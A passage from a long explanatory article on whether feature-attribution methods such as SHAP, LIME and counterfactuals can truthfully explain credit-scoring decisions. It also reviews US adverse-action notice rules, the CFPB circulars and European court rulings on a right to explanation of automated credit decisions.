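A class is rich enough if its functions can bend in this way, as ordinary neural networks and functions made of straight pieces can. The theorem doesn't apply to a plain weighted sum because it can't bend. With a weighted sum, someone who knows the baseline can recover a feature's weight by dividing its attribution by the applicant's distance from the baseline on that feature.

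The third step also needs a baseline some distance from the applicant. If the bank compared her with someone who owes €9,000, the attribution would be 0.1 under model A and −0.08 under model B, and she could tell the models apart. But making that comparison just means running the model on one nearby case.

### Three tasks, and how often attributions fail

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to three tasks. The first is to describe the model's local behaviour, for example whether changing a feature by up to some amount δ would barely change the output. The second is recourse, or advice on how to change the outcome. This requires knowing whether the model's output is higher on average when the feature rises by up to δ or when it falls by up to δ. If δ is €5,000, the applicant's score under model A would average 1.25 for higher debts and 0.75 for lower ones. Under model B it would average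 0.58 for higher debts and 1.08 for lower ones, so the right advice is the opposite.

The third task is to find spurious features, which a model shouldn't rely on. An engineer might want to check that a model reading X-rays ignores the label a hospital prints in the corner. The engineer has to decide whether the output depends on the label for X-rays similar to the one in question.

A theorem about the worst case does not establish how often attributions mislead in practice. That rate depends on which models one considers typical. For a score of ax + bx², with the same applicant and baseline as before, the attribution is a + b and the slope is a + 2b. If a and b are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs only about 10% of the time, so the attribution would usually have the right sign. Among models like B, in which one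 of a and b is positive and the other negative, the figure is about 20%.

Trained models are better evidence than invented formulas. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that researchers have seen explanation methods fail many times in practice. The theorem may not explain all of those failures, and the methods could work better for a bank with a smooth model.

### Asking the model instead

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also offers an alternative to attribution. Once somebody has stated the task, running the model repeatedly on altered cases can answer the question better. One query about a debt of €9,000 is enough to distinguish model A from model B. For the recourse task, one can draw random debts above and below the applicant's, run the model on each and compare the average outputs for the two groups.

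The number of queries needed depends on how many features may change. Trying three values of one feature takes three queries, but trying every combination of three values for ten features takes 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

This approach also avoids most of the disagreement between attribution methods, because the score of an altered application is a fact about the model. Somebody still has to decide how large a change to consider, and whether to alter a person's income without altering the debts that tend to go with it.

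The bank can easily run tens of thousands of queries. So can an auditor or regulator with access to the model, but a refused applicant usually can't. A lender has reasons to restrict access, because a competitor with unlimited queries might be able to copy the model, and applicants might look for entries to falsify. The bank could still run queries for the applicant, for example to find out whether repaying €3,000 would have got her the loan. It would have to keep the version of the model that refused her, and she would have to trust the bank's answer. The answer also wouldn't show whether the refusal was right, which is a separate problem if she wants to contest it.

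### Ways around the theorem

The gradient and LIME are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The gradient is 1 for one debt model and −1 for the other, a difference that SHAP misses. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can succeed at a version of the local-behaviour task.

Methods outside the theorem have other limits. *Explainable AI needs formalization* summarizes proofs that the gradient, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactuals can all give importance to suppressor variables, which are features with no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose repayment depends on regular salary, but the bank's file records only total income and the year's bonus. Subtracting the bonus from the total gives the salary, so a good model gives the bonus a negative weight, even if people with large bonuses repay as often as everyone else. Someone reading the explanation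 could wrongly conclude that a large bonus is a warning sign. The explanation is still right about the model, so this objection matters mainly to people who want to use it to learn about borrowers.

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, reply to Bilodeau and colleagues that the theorem concerns attributions at a single point. SHAP values calculated for every possible debt could be plotted as a curve. For models A and B the curves would be x and 3x − 2x², and would show what happens at €9,000. Enouen and Liu prove that such curves are enough to answer every question about a model's behaviour if and only if the model has no interactions. They use the version of SHAP that keeps correlations and count overlapping information between features as a kind of interaction.

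This reply doesn't help the applicant much, because she receives only the values for her own case, not the curve. Producing the curve also requires running the model on many altered cases, which is what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend anyway.

Enouen and Liu suggest a practical check for whether a dataset suits SHAP. One trains an additive model, which is a sum of single-feature curves, and compares it with the complicated model. If the additive model is equally accurate or can reproduce the other's predictions, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy on that data. The additive models fell short in three of their experiments:

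| Task | Additive model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting demand for rental bikes (error) | 17.4% | 6.6% |
| Identifying the trees in a forest area (accuracy) | 72.4% | 80.4% |
| Recognizing 200 bird species in photographs (accuracy) | 33.2% | 65.0% |

Equal accuracy is a weaker check than reproducing the predictions, since two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. But a bank whose additive model passed the check could use it to make decisions and show applicants the model's curves, with no need for SHAP.

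### What an explanation rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether an attribution can answer particular questions. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) apply a less demanding test by asking whether an explanation tells the applicant anything beyond what she knows from her score.

She starts with some background knowledge, for example that the bank uses a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Let F be the set of all models she considers possible. Knowing her own score narrows F to the models that would give her that score, F_predict. The explanation narrows it further to F_explain, the models that would give her both the score and the explanation. Now draw a random sample S of other people and list every combination of scores that the models in each set could give them. The explanation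 is informative if, for large enough samples,

Pr[ combinations possible under F_explain ⊊ combinations possible under F_predict ] > 0

where ⊊ means that the first list is part of the second and strictly smaller. Ruling out a single combination is enough. If an explanation is uninformative, then for practically any sample of people, every set of scores that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it.

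In the debt example, whether the gradient is informative depends on F. If the applicant knows that the score is a straight-line function of debt, only model A fits her score of 1 and a gradient of 1. She can then work out that someone who owes €20,000 scores 2, so the gradient is informative. But suppose the model may depart from a straight line by wobbles too small to matter to anyone's score. A wobble can be very steep over a very short stretch, so the slope at exactly €10,000 could be anything. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is then completely uninformative.

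They prove similar pairs of results for other explanations. The table includes anchors, which are rules such as "among people with at least two missed payments, the model refuses 95%".

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function or any polynomial | a function whose slope is limited and can't change abruptly |
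| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that is certainly the closest | – | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The proof for SHAP relies on how SHAP fills in absent features. The applicant's SHAP values depend on the model's average score and on its scores for cases that share at least one exact value with her, such as her income to the cent. A deep enough tree can put each person in the random sample into a separate, tiny compartment that contains no such cases. The tree can then give these people any scores without changing her SHAP values. The result holds even for additive models built from trees of any depth, so a single SHAP explanation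 has this limit even when the features don't interact.

These proofs don't apply to a counterfactual if the bank can guarantee that it is the closest possible one. If a debt of €7,000 is the nearest that would get the loan, the applicant knows the model refuses everyone closer to her than that. Practical search programs usually can't give this guarantee. They find some nearby case with a different result, and without further knowledge of the model, it describes only that one case. With an anchor that has no exceptions, she likewise knows the decision for a whole region of cases.

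### Worst cases and ordinary models

The negative results hold even when the bank is honest and the calculations are exact, so better software wouldn't help. Günther and colleagues also prove that any finite number of explanations is as uninformative as one. This may seem surprising, because someone who had seen a thousand SHAP explanations, all with a similar number for debt, would reasonably expect a similar number for the next applicant.

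The theorem doesn't contradict that expectation, because it concerns only what the explanations rule out with certainty, and it covers every model in the class, however unlikely training is to produce it. Günther and colleagues leave reasoning from probabilities to future research, and say that explanations can still be useful for exploring data or finding faults in software. Their results apply only to data in tables.

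The positive results need equally careful reading because, as Günther and colleagues say themselves, an informative explanation may still be useless. A tree of depth K sorts people into at most 2ᴷ groups. For an applicant whose score is known, it can therefore match any scores for 2ᴷ − 1 other people. If she also has a counterfactual, that takes up one more group and leaves 2ᴷ − 2. With a depth of 3, the number falls from 7 to 6, a noticeable restriction. With a depth of 20, it falls from 1,048,575 to 1,048,574. The counterfactual is informative in both cases, but in the second she has learned next to nothing. Many credit models add up hundreds of small trees, which is equivalent to using a single very deep tree.

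How much a reader can learn from a SHAP explanation depends on what they already know about the model. An auditor who knows that a bank uses a tree of depth 3 can learn something from the explanation, but an applicant who knows only that it is some kind of tree learns nothing certain from the same numbers. The bank could therefore improve its explanation without recalculating it, by disclosing how complicated the model is, though most applicants couldn't do much with a tree depth.

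*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, proposes a more readable version of this idea. In its example, a bank refuses a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. If she saves for two years and then reapplies, she is assuming that a balance above $14,000 would work as well and that being two years older makes no difference. The paper shows a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, for which assumptions like these fail.

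An explanation card would state how far the advice holds. A sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant without savings to save 100 marks. It adds that any larger amount also works as long as she doesn't open a checking account, and that her housing doesn't matter, but that a new job or another dependant might change the decision. A counterfactual with a stated region of this kind is provably informative, however complicated the model is.

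They design a similar card for doctors who use SHAP to understand a model's prediction of heart disease. The software takes the 50 patients most similar to the doctor's patient, varies each one's age, and records how the prediction changes. The card shows the largest and smallest changes as two lines. If the lines are far apart, the doctor knows not to use the SHAP values to judge how the prediction would change if the patient were older.

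Both cards depend on queries that only someone with access to the model can run. They make the provider responsible for stating what follows from an explanation, which seems fairer than expecting an applicant to know. A card can also show that nothing useful follows, for instance if the advice holds only when the applicant's circumstances hardly change.

### When the bank trains its model again

The results so far concern one fixed model, but banks retrain their models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a different theorem, about rankings of features by their overall importance in a model. In the paper, a ranking is faithful if it matches the model it describes, stable if it stays the same when the bank retrains the model, and complete if it ranks every feature without ties. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to numbers adding up. The paper also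 wrongly describes Bilodeau's theorem as a proof that completeness, in the adding-up sense, can't coexist with linearity. SHAP and integrated gradients have both.

Their own proof takes four lines, and they checked it with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. If two features, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on them in opposite orders. A faithful ranking must then put income above the ratio for one model and below it for the other. A stable ranking must use the same order for both models, and a complete one can't rank the two features as tied.

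In one paper's credit example, SHAP can rank income first in about half of 20 retrainings and the debt ratio first in the rest, although only the random starting point of the training differs. The paper also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. This problem is more ordinary than the deep trees and steep wobbles in the other proofs, because features in credit files are often correlated.

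Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models, averaging their SHAP values and reporting a tie between interchangeable features. They say this reduces reversals to below 1%. However, a bank uses one model to refuse an applicant, and the average describes 25. If that model relied mainly on her income, a reported tie would misdescribe it, though she would learn from the tie that income might have come second if the bank had trained the model on another day.

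## Reasons for credit denial in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids them to discriminate by race, sex and other protected characteristics, and Congress amended it in 1976 to require lenders to explain refusals. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant. This letter, called an adverse action notice, must either give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or state that the applicant can get them by asking within 60 days. Lenders must also send one for some less serious decisions, such as cutting an existing credit limit.

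### What the letter contains

A typical denial letter names the loan or card the applicant requested, states that the lender refused it and lists up to four short reasons. Regulation B includes sample forms with a checklist of reasons, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "Length of employment". A lender can pick reasons from the checklist or write its own.

When a lender denies credit using a scoring system, the reasons it gives must be factors the system actually scored, according to the official commentary on Regulation B. The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. It must list every principal reason, even one that seems to the applicant unrelated to repaying a loan, such as the age of their car. But it needn't explain how a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence"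 is acceptable without adding that the period was too short. The commentary also discourages listing more than four reasons.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies if the lender used a credit report. The letter must then name the company that supplied the report, and she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. The Federal Register (2024) notes that this law also covers employers, landlords and insurers who turn someone down because of such a report, while the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only creditors.

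### Three comparisons, three letters

Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a denial but doesn't prescribe a single way to find them. Its commentary describes two acceptable methods, which identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of applicants who only just passed or of all applicants. Lenders can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. One possible alternative is to measure how far the applicant fell below the maximum for each factor, which amounts to a comparison with a perfect applicant.

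Suppose a bank adds up points for five factors and approves anyone with at least 180. An applicant scores 150. The table gives the points for each comparison, with her shortfall in brackets.

| Factor | Applicant | Just-approved average | Average of all applicants | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 45 (5) | 58 (18) | 70 (30) |
| Credit use | 30 | 45 (15) | 40 (10) | 50 (20) |
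| Length of credit history | 20 | 22 (2) | 24 (4) | 60 (40) |
| Recent enquiries | 25 | 33 (8) | 28 (3) | 35 (10) |
| Income | 35 | 35 (0) | 40 (5) | 50 (15) |
| Total | 150 | 180 (30) | 190 (40) | 265 (115) |

If the letter gives two reasons, they are credit use and recent enquiries under the first comparison, payment history and credit use under the second, and length of credit history and payment history under the third. The model is a plain sum, so interactions between factors don't cause these differences. As with the refused loan explained in six ways, the order of the reasons depends on whom the bank compares the applicant with.

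The just-approved comparison seems best suited to someone who asks why she wasn't approved, because its shortfalls add up to exactly the 30 points she lacked. Comparison with the maximum is the least suitable. It puts length of credit history first mainly because that factor has a wide range, although the average applicant gets only 24 of the 60 points. The two methods recommended in the commentary share only one of their two reasons here, so requiring results "substantially similar" to one or the other is a loose standard.

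Shapley values extend this method to models that don't simply add up a separate score for each factor. When a model does add up separate scores and the calculation treats the factors as independent, the Shapley values measured against a group of just-approved applicants equal the shortfalls in the table. When factors interact, a factor has no separate score that a bank could compare with an average, and the commentary doesn't cover how to divide the joint effects.

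*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) describes how lenders identify the reasons for a denial. Some compare each refused applicant with an accepted counterpart, who is either the same for everyone or chosen to resemble the applicant. Others calculate how much each feature contributes to the difference between the applicant and a group of approved borrowers. Some reasons don't come from the model. For example, a bank may refuse everyone with a recorded bankruptcy, whatever their score.

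The lender then has to translate the features into reasons that a customer can read. A model may contain separate features for mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, and the letter might combine them as late mortgage payments. This makes the letter easier to understand, but the lender still has to summarize a model with thousands of features in about four phrases. Lenders also use broad phrases because, as Blattner and colleagues mention, the standard wording reduces legal uncertainty and reveals less to competitors.

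### A test on real credit records

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation in Washington, ran a study with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school to test whether software can find the right features. The team first published it in 2022 and updated it in July 2023. The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures funded the study.

The data came from one of the three national credit bureaus. The researchers selected about 650,000 people who had applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012 and used 652 features from their credit reports, such as balances, late payments and recent enquiries. The models predicted whether someone would default seriously within two years of opening a card.

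The team built four models. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 features, while a larger neural network and XGBoost, a model that adds up many small decision trees, used all 652. If we pick one person who defaulted and one who didn't, XGBoost gives the defaulter the higher risk 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the logistic regression. A bank therefore has a reason to prefer the more complicated model. In the COMPAS and German Credit experiments, by contrast, the neural network was the least accurate.

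Seven companies that sell software for explaining models took part in the study, and five of them supplied reasons for refusals. The researchers added four versions of open-source software, for a total of nine tools. Each tool had to name four features for each of 3,000 applicants whom XGBoost gave more than a 10% chance of default, the study's threshold for refusal.

Four of the nine tools, which the study calls raw SHAP, listed the four features with the largest SHAP values in the direction of default. Two listed the features with the largest SHAP values regardless of direction, so their lists could include features that had helped the applicant. The other three used LIME.

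### Whether the reasons mattered to the model

Nobody knew the correct reasons for the 3,000 refusals, so the researchers designed two tests of faithfulness, which they call fidelity. In the first, they looked for the applicant who most closely matched the refused one on the four named features. If those features explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse that applicant too. In the second, they changed the four features in the refused applicant's favour where possible and measured how far her predicted risk fell. They also ran both tests with four features chosen at random.

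| Model and test | Raw SHAP | LIME | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two complex models: similar applicants accepted (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Two complex models: refusals reversed by the changes (higher is better) | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Logistic regression: similar applicants accepted | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Logistic regression: refusals reversed by the changes | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On the complex models, the raw SHAP tools were clearly better than chance. All four also passed a harder version of the second test, which required that changing the named features lower the predicted risk more than changing the four features most closely correlated with them. LIME barely beat random choice on these models, and changing the features it named slightly raised the predicted risk on average.

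The study's most important finding is that some tools found features that mattered to the refusal despite the model's complexity, which is good news for applicants. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a summary for policymakers, likewise concludes that some tools are reliable even for complex models, although none did best at every regulatory task. The open-source tools were about as good as the commercial ones, so a small lender wouldn't have to buy expensive software. A bank that uses a complex model would have trouble arguing that nobody can give specific reasons for its decisions.

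The tests are less conclusive about which method is best. On the logistic regression, changing the features LIME named reversed more refusals than changing those raw SHAP named, but raw SHAP was better at finding similar applicants whom the model also refused. The first test, which matches applicants on a feature, can also mislead because people who are alike on one feature tend to be alike on those correlated with it. A tool could therefore pass by naming postcode when the model used only income, and postcode would be an unlawful reason because the model never scored it. The second test would expose this mistake, since changing a feature the model ignores has no effect.

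The effect is also modest. Changing the four features identified by the raw SHAP tools lowered the predicted risk by about four percentage points on average, and even the best tool's features reversed only 15% of refusals on the complex models. Blattner and colleagues explain that each feature has little influence when a model contains hundreds, and that many applicants' predicted risk was far above the threshold. Even the four most important features can account for only a small part of the decision.

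### How many reasons two tools shared

The researchers then counted how many of the four features each pair of tools shared for the same applicant and model. Two random lists of four would share 0.36 features on average if drawn from 44 features, and 0.02 if drawn from 652.

| Pairs of tools compared | Logistic regression | Complex models |
|---|---|---|
| Raw SHAP with raw SHAP | 2.38 | 1.79 |
| LIME with LIME | 1.14 | 0.31 |
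| All pairs | 1.76 | 0.74 |

For a complex model, even two good tools agreed on fewer than two reasons out of four. This is far more than chance would produce, but an applicant would still see mostly different reasons if the bank switched from one tool to the other.

Blattner and colleagues consider this less worrying than it looks, because two tools may choose different features that contain nearly the same information. They report that most of the disagreement among the good tools disappears after accounting for correlations and grouping related features. Their figures support this only for very broad groups. Grouping features into 14 categories, such as credit use or severe delinquency, raised the number of reasons the raw SHAP tools shared on the complex models from 1.79 to 2.25, which removes about a fifth of the disagreement. Grouping them only by type of loan, such as mortgage or credit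 card, raised it to 3.10, but "credit card" would hardly be a specific reason to give in a denial letter.

They also measured the correlation between the features that two tools ranked in the same position. For raw SHAP on the complex models, it averaged 0.45, compared with 0.17 for random pairs of features. The 0.45 average presumably includes cases where both tools named the same feature, which have a correlation of 1, so we can't conclude from it that the features are close substitutes when the tools disagree.

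The reasons also changed with the model. When the same raw SHAP tool was used to explain XGBoost and the larger neural network, only 30% of the features it listed for an applicant were the same. Two banks could train different models on the same credit records, refuse the same person and send her letters with only one reason in common. Both letters could be correct, because each bank has to report what counted in its own model.

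These results may not fully apply to real letters. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some features from the companies, so nobody translated the features into reasons that a customer would see. Translating them could hide some disagreements or create others. The models also went through less testing and revision than a bank's would. The researchers disguised which company produced which result, so the study can help a bank choose a type of method, but not a product.

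### Why a reason may not help her get the loan

The law requires the lender to explain its decision, but not to advise the applicant on how to reverse it. Many people still hope the letter will help applicants qualify next time. To test whether it could, Blattner and colleagues asked the companies for realistic changes, four or fewer if possible, that would get an applicant approved within a year. The researchers told the companies which features a person could change in that time and how much people's features usually changed, then entered the proposed changes into the model.

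| Model | Average number of changes | Refusals reversed, average tool | Refusals reversed, best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 100%, with 4 changes |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 100%, with 4 changes |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 98%, with 235 changes |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% | 73%, with 538 changes |

No applicant could follow a list of 235 instructions, although one action, such as paying off a credit card, would change many features at once. For the logistic regression, 52% of the changes proposed by the tool with the perfect result were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data, which makes that result less impressive. For XGBoost, the least successful tool proposed only four changes and reversed 7% of refusals.

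The features in these routes to approval often differed from the reasons for the refusal. For about a third of applicants, a company's list of reasons and its route had no feature in common, so an applicant who treats the reasons as instructions may work on the wrong things. Two companies' routes for the same applicant usually shared no features either. This matters less than disagreement about the reasons, because there may be several good routes to approval.

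Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan had already explained why this might happen in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). They treat counterfactuals and lists of principal reasons as one kind of explanation, because both pick out a few features and leave out the rest. They argue that such explanations are useful only if several easily overlooked assumptions hold.

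One assumption is that changing a feature corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant whose denial letter mentions low income might take a better-paid job, but that would reset her length of employment, which the model may also score. Another assumption is that the training data alone can put features on a common scale. The data may show that a $5,000 raise is as common as closing two credit cards, but not that this applicant could close the cards today and has no prospect of a raise.

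Barocas and colleagues also question the assumption that a feature matters only to the decision at hand. A parent who works longer hours to qualify for a loan, for example, could be left with nobody to look after her children. Such explanations also tend to assume that the model stays the same, that its output is a yes or no, and that increasing a favorable feature never hurts the applicant. But banks retrain their models, and many lenders vary the interest rate instead of just approving or refusing. Some borrowing can also improve an applicant's chances while more reduces them, as in the earlier debt example.

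A lender could try to meet these objections by tailoring the reasons to the applicant. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because the lender would have to learn much more about her life to respect her freedom to run it. More detailed reasons would also reveal more of the model, which lenders want to keep secret. Whoever selects the few features to mention gains power over the applicant, which is more serious when the lender has something to hide.

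These objections count against the letter as advice, but they matter less for its other purposes, which are to expose discrimination and to let people correct errors in their credit reports. An applicant can dispute a late payment that never happened, even though she can't change her past.

### What regulators say about complex models

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, published two circulars on how it interprets existing law when lenders use complex models to deny credit. In the first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), the agency took the position that lenders must give applicants specific reasons for a denial however complex the algorithm, and that failing to understand their own model is no excuse. The agency also reminded lenders to check that any post hoc explanations they use are accurate but, as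 Blattner and colleagues point out, it didn't specify how.

The second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), concerned the checklist in the sample forms. The agency issued it in September 2023, and it was officially published in April 2024. The agency warned lenders not to tick the nearest item if it didn't accurately describe the real reason. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of what she bought, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

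Neither circular is in force. On 12 May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars (SBA Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, 2025). In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency gave three reasons: it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and made compliance less burdensome, it was cutting back its own enforcement, and it didn't think anyone's reliance on the documents was a reason to keep them. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" while its review continued. The law firm Morgan Lewis still listed both circulars as withdrawn in its *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated on 2 April 2026.

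Lenders must still give specific reasons after the withdrawal, because the Act and Regulation B require them. In its notice, the CFPB says that many of the withdrawn documents misread the law, but it doesn't name these two circulars as examples or offer another reading of them. A lender who writes only "our algorithm declined your application" would therefore still be taking a legal risk. Other federal agencies and the states can enforce consumer law, and refused applicants can sue under the Act. But the CFPB has said it will give low priority to pursuing lenders who depart from withdrawn guidance. Applicants have probably lost the most protection in borderline cases, such as when a lender gives a checklist reason that is only roughly right.

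In July 2026, Michelle Bowman, who is in charge of bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, argued that AI can expand access to credit and that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman*). That November, Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that rental and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending (PYMNTS, 2026, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*).

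An accurate letter can't solve the problem Barr warned about. Suppose a model gives heavy weight to rental history, which is closely related to race in the applicant's city. A letter that lists "rental history" describes the model correctly, but the applicant can't tell from it whether the bank has refused an unusual number of people of her race, because she would need data on other applicants.

### What she can check

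An applicant can first check whether the denial letter gives reasons. If it only mentions her right to them, she has 60 days to request them. If the only reason given is a low score or the bank's internal policy, she can object that this doesn't meet Regulation B's requirements.

The applicant can also check the facts behind the refusal. If a credit report contributed to it, she can order a free copy within 60 days and look for the entries behind each reason. The letter may say "delinquent past or present credit obligations" without identifying the debt, so she may have to go through the whole report to find it. Her rights depend on where the lender got its information. If a rental record came from a reporting company, she has a right to see and dispute it. If it came directly from her landlord, she has a right to ask the lender what kind of information it was, but not the same right to a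 copy.

The applicant can't tell from the letter whom the bank compared her with, which software chose the reasons, or whether a fifth factor counted almost as much as the fourth. She also can't tell how many points each reason took off her score, or whether two reasons lowered it only in combination. If another lender gives her a different list, that isn't evidence of a mistake, since that lender probably uses another model.

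As with the refused loan, the choice of comparison affects which errors an applicant is likely to find. If the credit bureau had recorded enquiries that the applicant with 150 points never authorized, only the letter based on just-approved applicants would lead her to check them. Even then, she couldn't know that correcting them would gain her at most 10 points when she needs 30.

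## European court rulings on what must be explained

American lenders must send reasons for a refusal or offer to send them, but in the European Union a refused applicant usually has to ask for them. Her main right to do so comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, and Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

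The GDPR doesn't define that phrase. One of its recitals (introductory paragraphs) mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but recitals only guide interpretation and create no rights of their own. No article repeats those words, so lawyers argued for years about whether the right existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose readings of EU law bind national courts, answered the question in 2025 in a dispute over a cheap phone contract.

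### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court papers call CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments. CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post on the case, but the score she knew about may not have been the one that decided her case.

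She complained to the data protection authority, and an Austrian court eventually found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by neither giving her meaningful information about the logic nor properly explaining why it couldn't. She still didn't get an explanation. When she tried to have the decision enforced, Vienna's administrative court had to work out what the company must disclose. The CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) records that the Vienna court decided in February 2022 to ask the CJEU, which replied on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22.

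The ruling's central requirement is that the company describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets CK understand which of her personal data it used, and how (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The explanation must also be concise and easily accessible, according to a passage of the judgment quoted by the German blog datenschutz-notizen. Sending her the algorithm is therefore not enough. A full description of every step is not enough either, as the Munich lawyer Thomas Helbing notes (Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). The explanation is meant to let her check that the data were accurate and lawfully processed, and to let her challenge the decision.

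The judges also suggested, but did not require, that a company could meet the requirement by telling the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. According to the summary on datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, the national court may treat such information as sufficiently transparent and intelligible.

The suggestion resembles Bilodeau and colleagues' alternative to attribution, which is to run the model on altered cases. But "a different result" could mean a different score or a different decision. For example, halving the refused loan applicant's credit use would lower her score but still leave her without the loan. A bank that runs its own model can report both the score and the decision. A company that only sells scores may not know the cutoff used by its customer, the bank or phone operator, and could then tell her only about the score.

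Dun & Bradstreet objected that an explanation could reveal its trade secrets or other people's data. The CJEU ruled that a company must give any information it considers protected to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. Member states can't have a rule that normally denies access when a trade secret is at stake.

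This procedure could also help when explanations conflict, although the judges designed it to deal with secrecy. An authority with a working copy of the model could change one entry and check whether the company's statement was true, which the applicant can't do. A written description of the method wouldn't be enough, and the authority would need staff who know how to run the test. On 11 March 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to draw its attention to the ruling.

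### Whether the score made the decision

CK's right depended on the assessment counting as an automated decision. Credit bureaus had long denied that their scores were decisions. Hubrig (2026) describes the result as a game of ping-pong in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary on the German site netzpolitik.org. The bank referred a refused customer to the bureau, which replied that it only supplied a probability and that the bank had decided.

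The CJEU (2023) had rejected the bureaus' argument in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, and a woman whose loan application a lender had refused. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. The judges held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the bureau would owe her no explanation and the lender might not have the information to give the one it owed.

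This made it hard for customers to prove their case, since they can't see how much weight a bank gave to a score. OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), a January ruling from a higher regional court in Bavaria, holds that the automated decision must take legal effect directly, without anyone else exercising their own judgement. It isn't enough for a bureau to produce a score or pass it on. Under this strict test, a customer could easily lose if a bank employee looked at the application, even if the employee always followed the score.

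### Four claimants against SCHUFA

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, ruled on four such disputes on 21 October 2026 (cases I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). The trade journalist Luis Rijo reports that the legal reasoning in the full judgments is almost identical (*SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, 2026).

SCHUFA calculates its scores by matching a person's data with groups of people who had similar data in the past. It sorts the data into types, such as past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year, credit use and length of credit history. In 2023, SCHUFA sent each of the four claimants a letter listing the scores it had sent to businesses over the previous twelve months, with the date, the estimated probability that the person would pay, and a risk rating for each type of data. Schebitz (2026) reports in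 *SCHUFA-Auskunft* that the claimants wanted to know about the procedure behind these figures and wanted SCHUFA to pay their legal costs from before the lawsuit.

The letters already contained something like a feature attribution, with one rating for each group of features. They didn't show how SCHUFA had arrived at a rating or how much each rating contributed to the score. A claimant could learn that her credit use counted as a risk, but not whether it mattered more than an old default.

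The judges decided that SCHUFA must supply this missing information if the score was decisive for a contract. It must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against one another. The judges rejected SCHUFA's general claim that this would reveal a protected algorithm. They also named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

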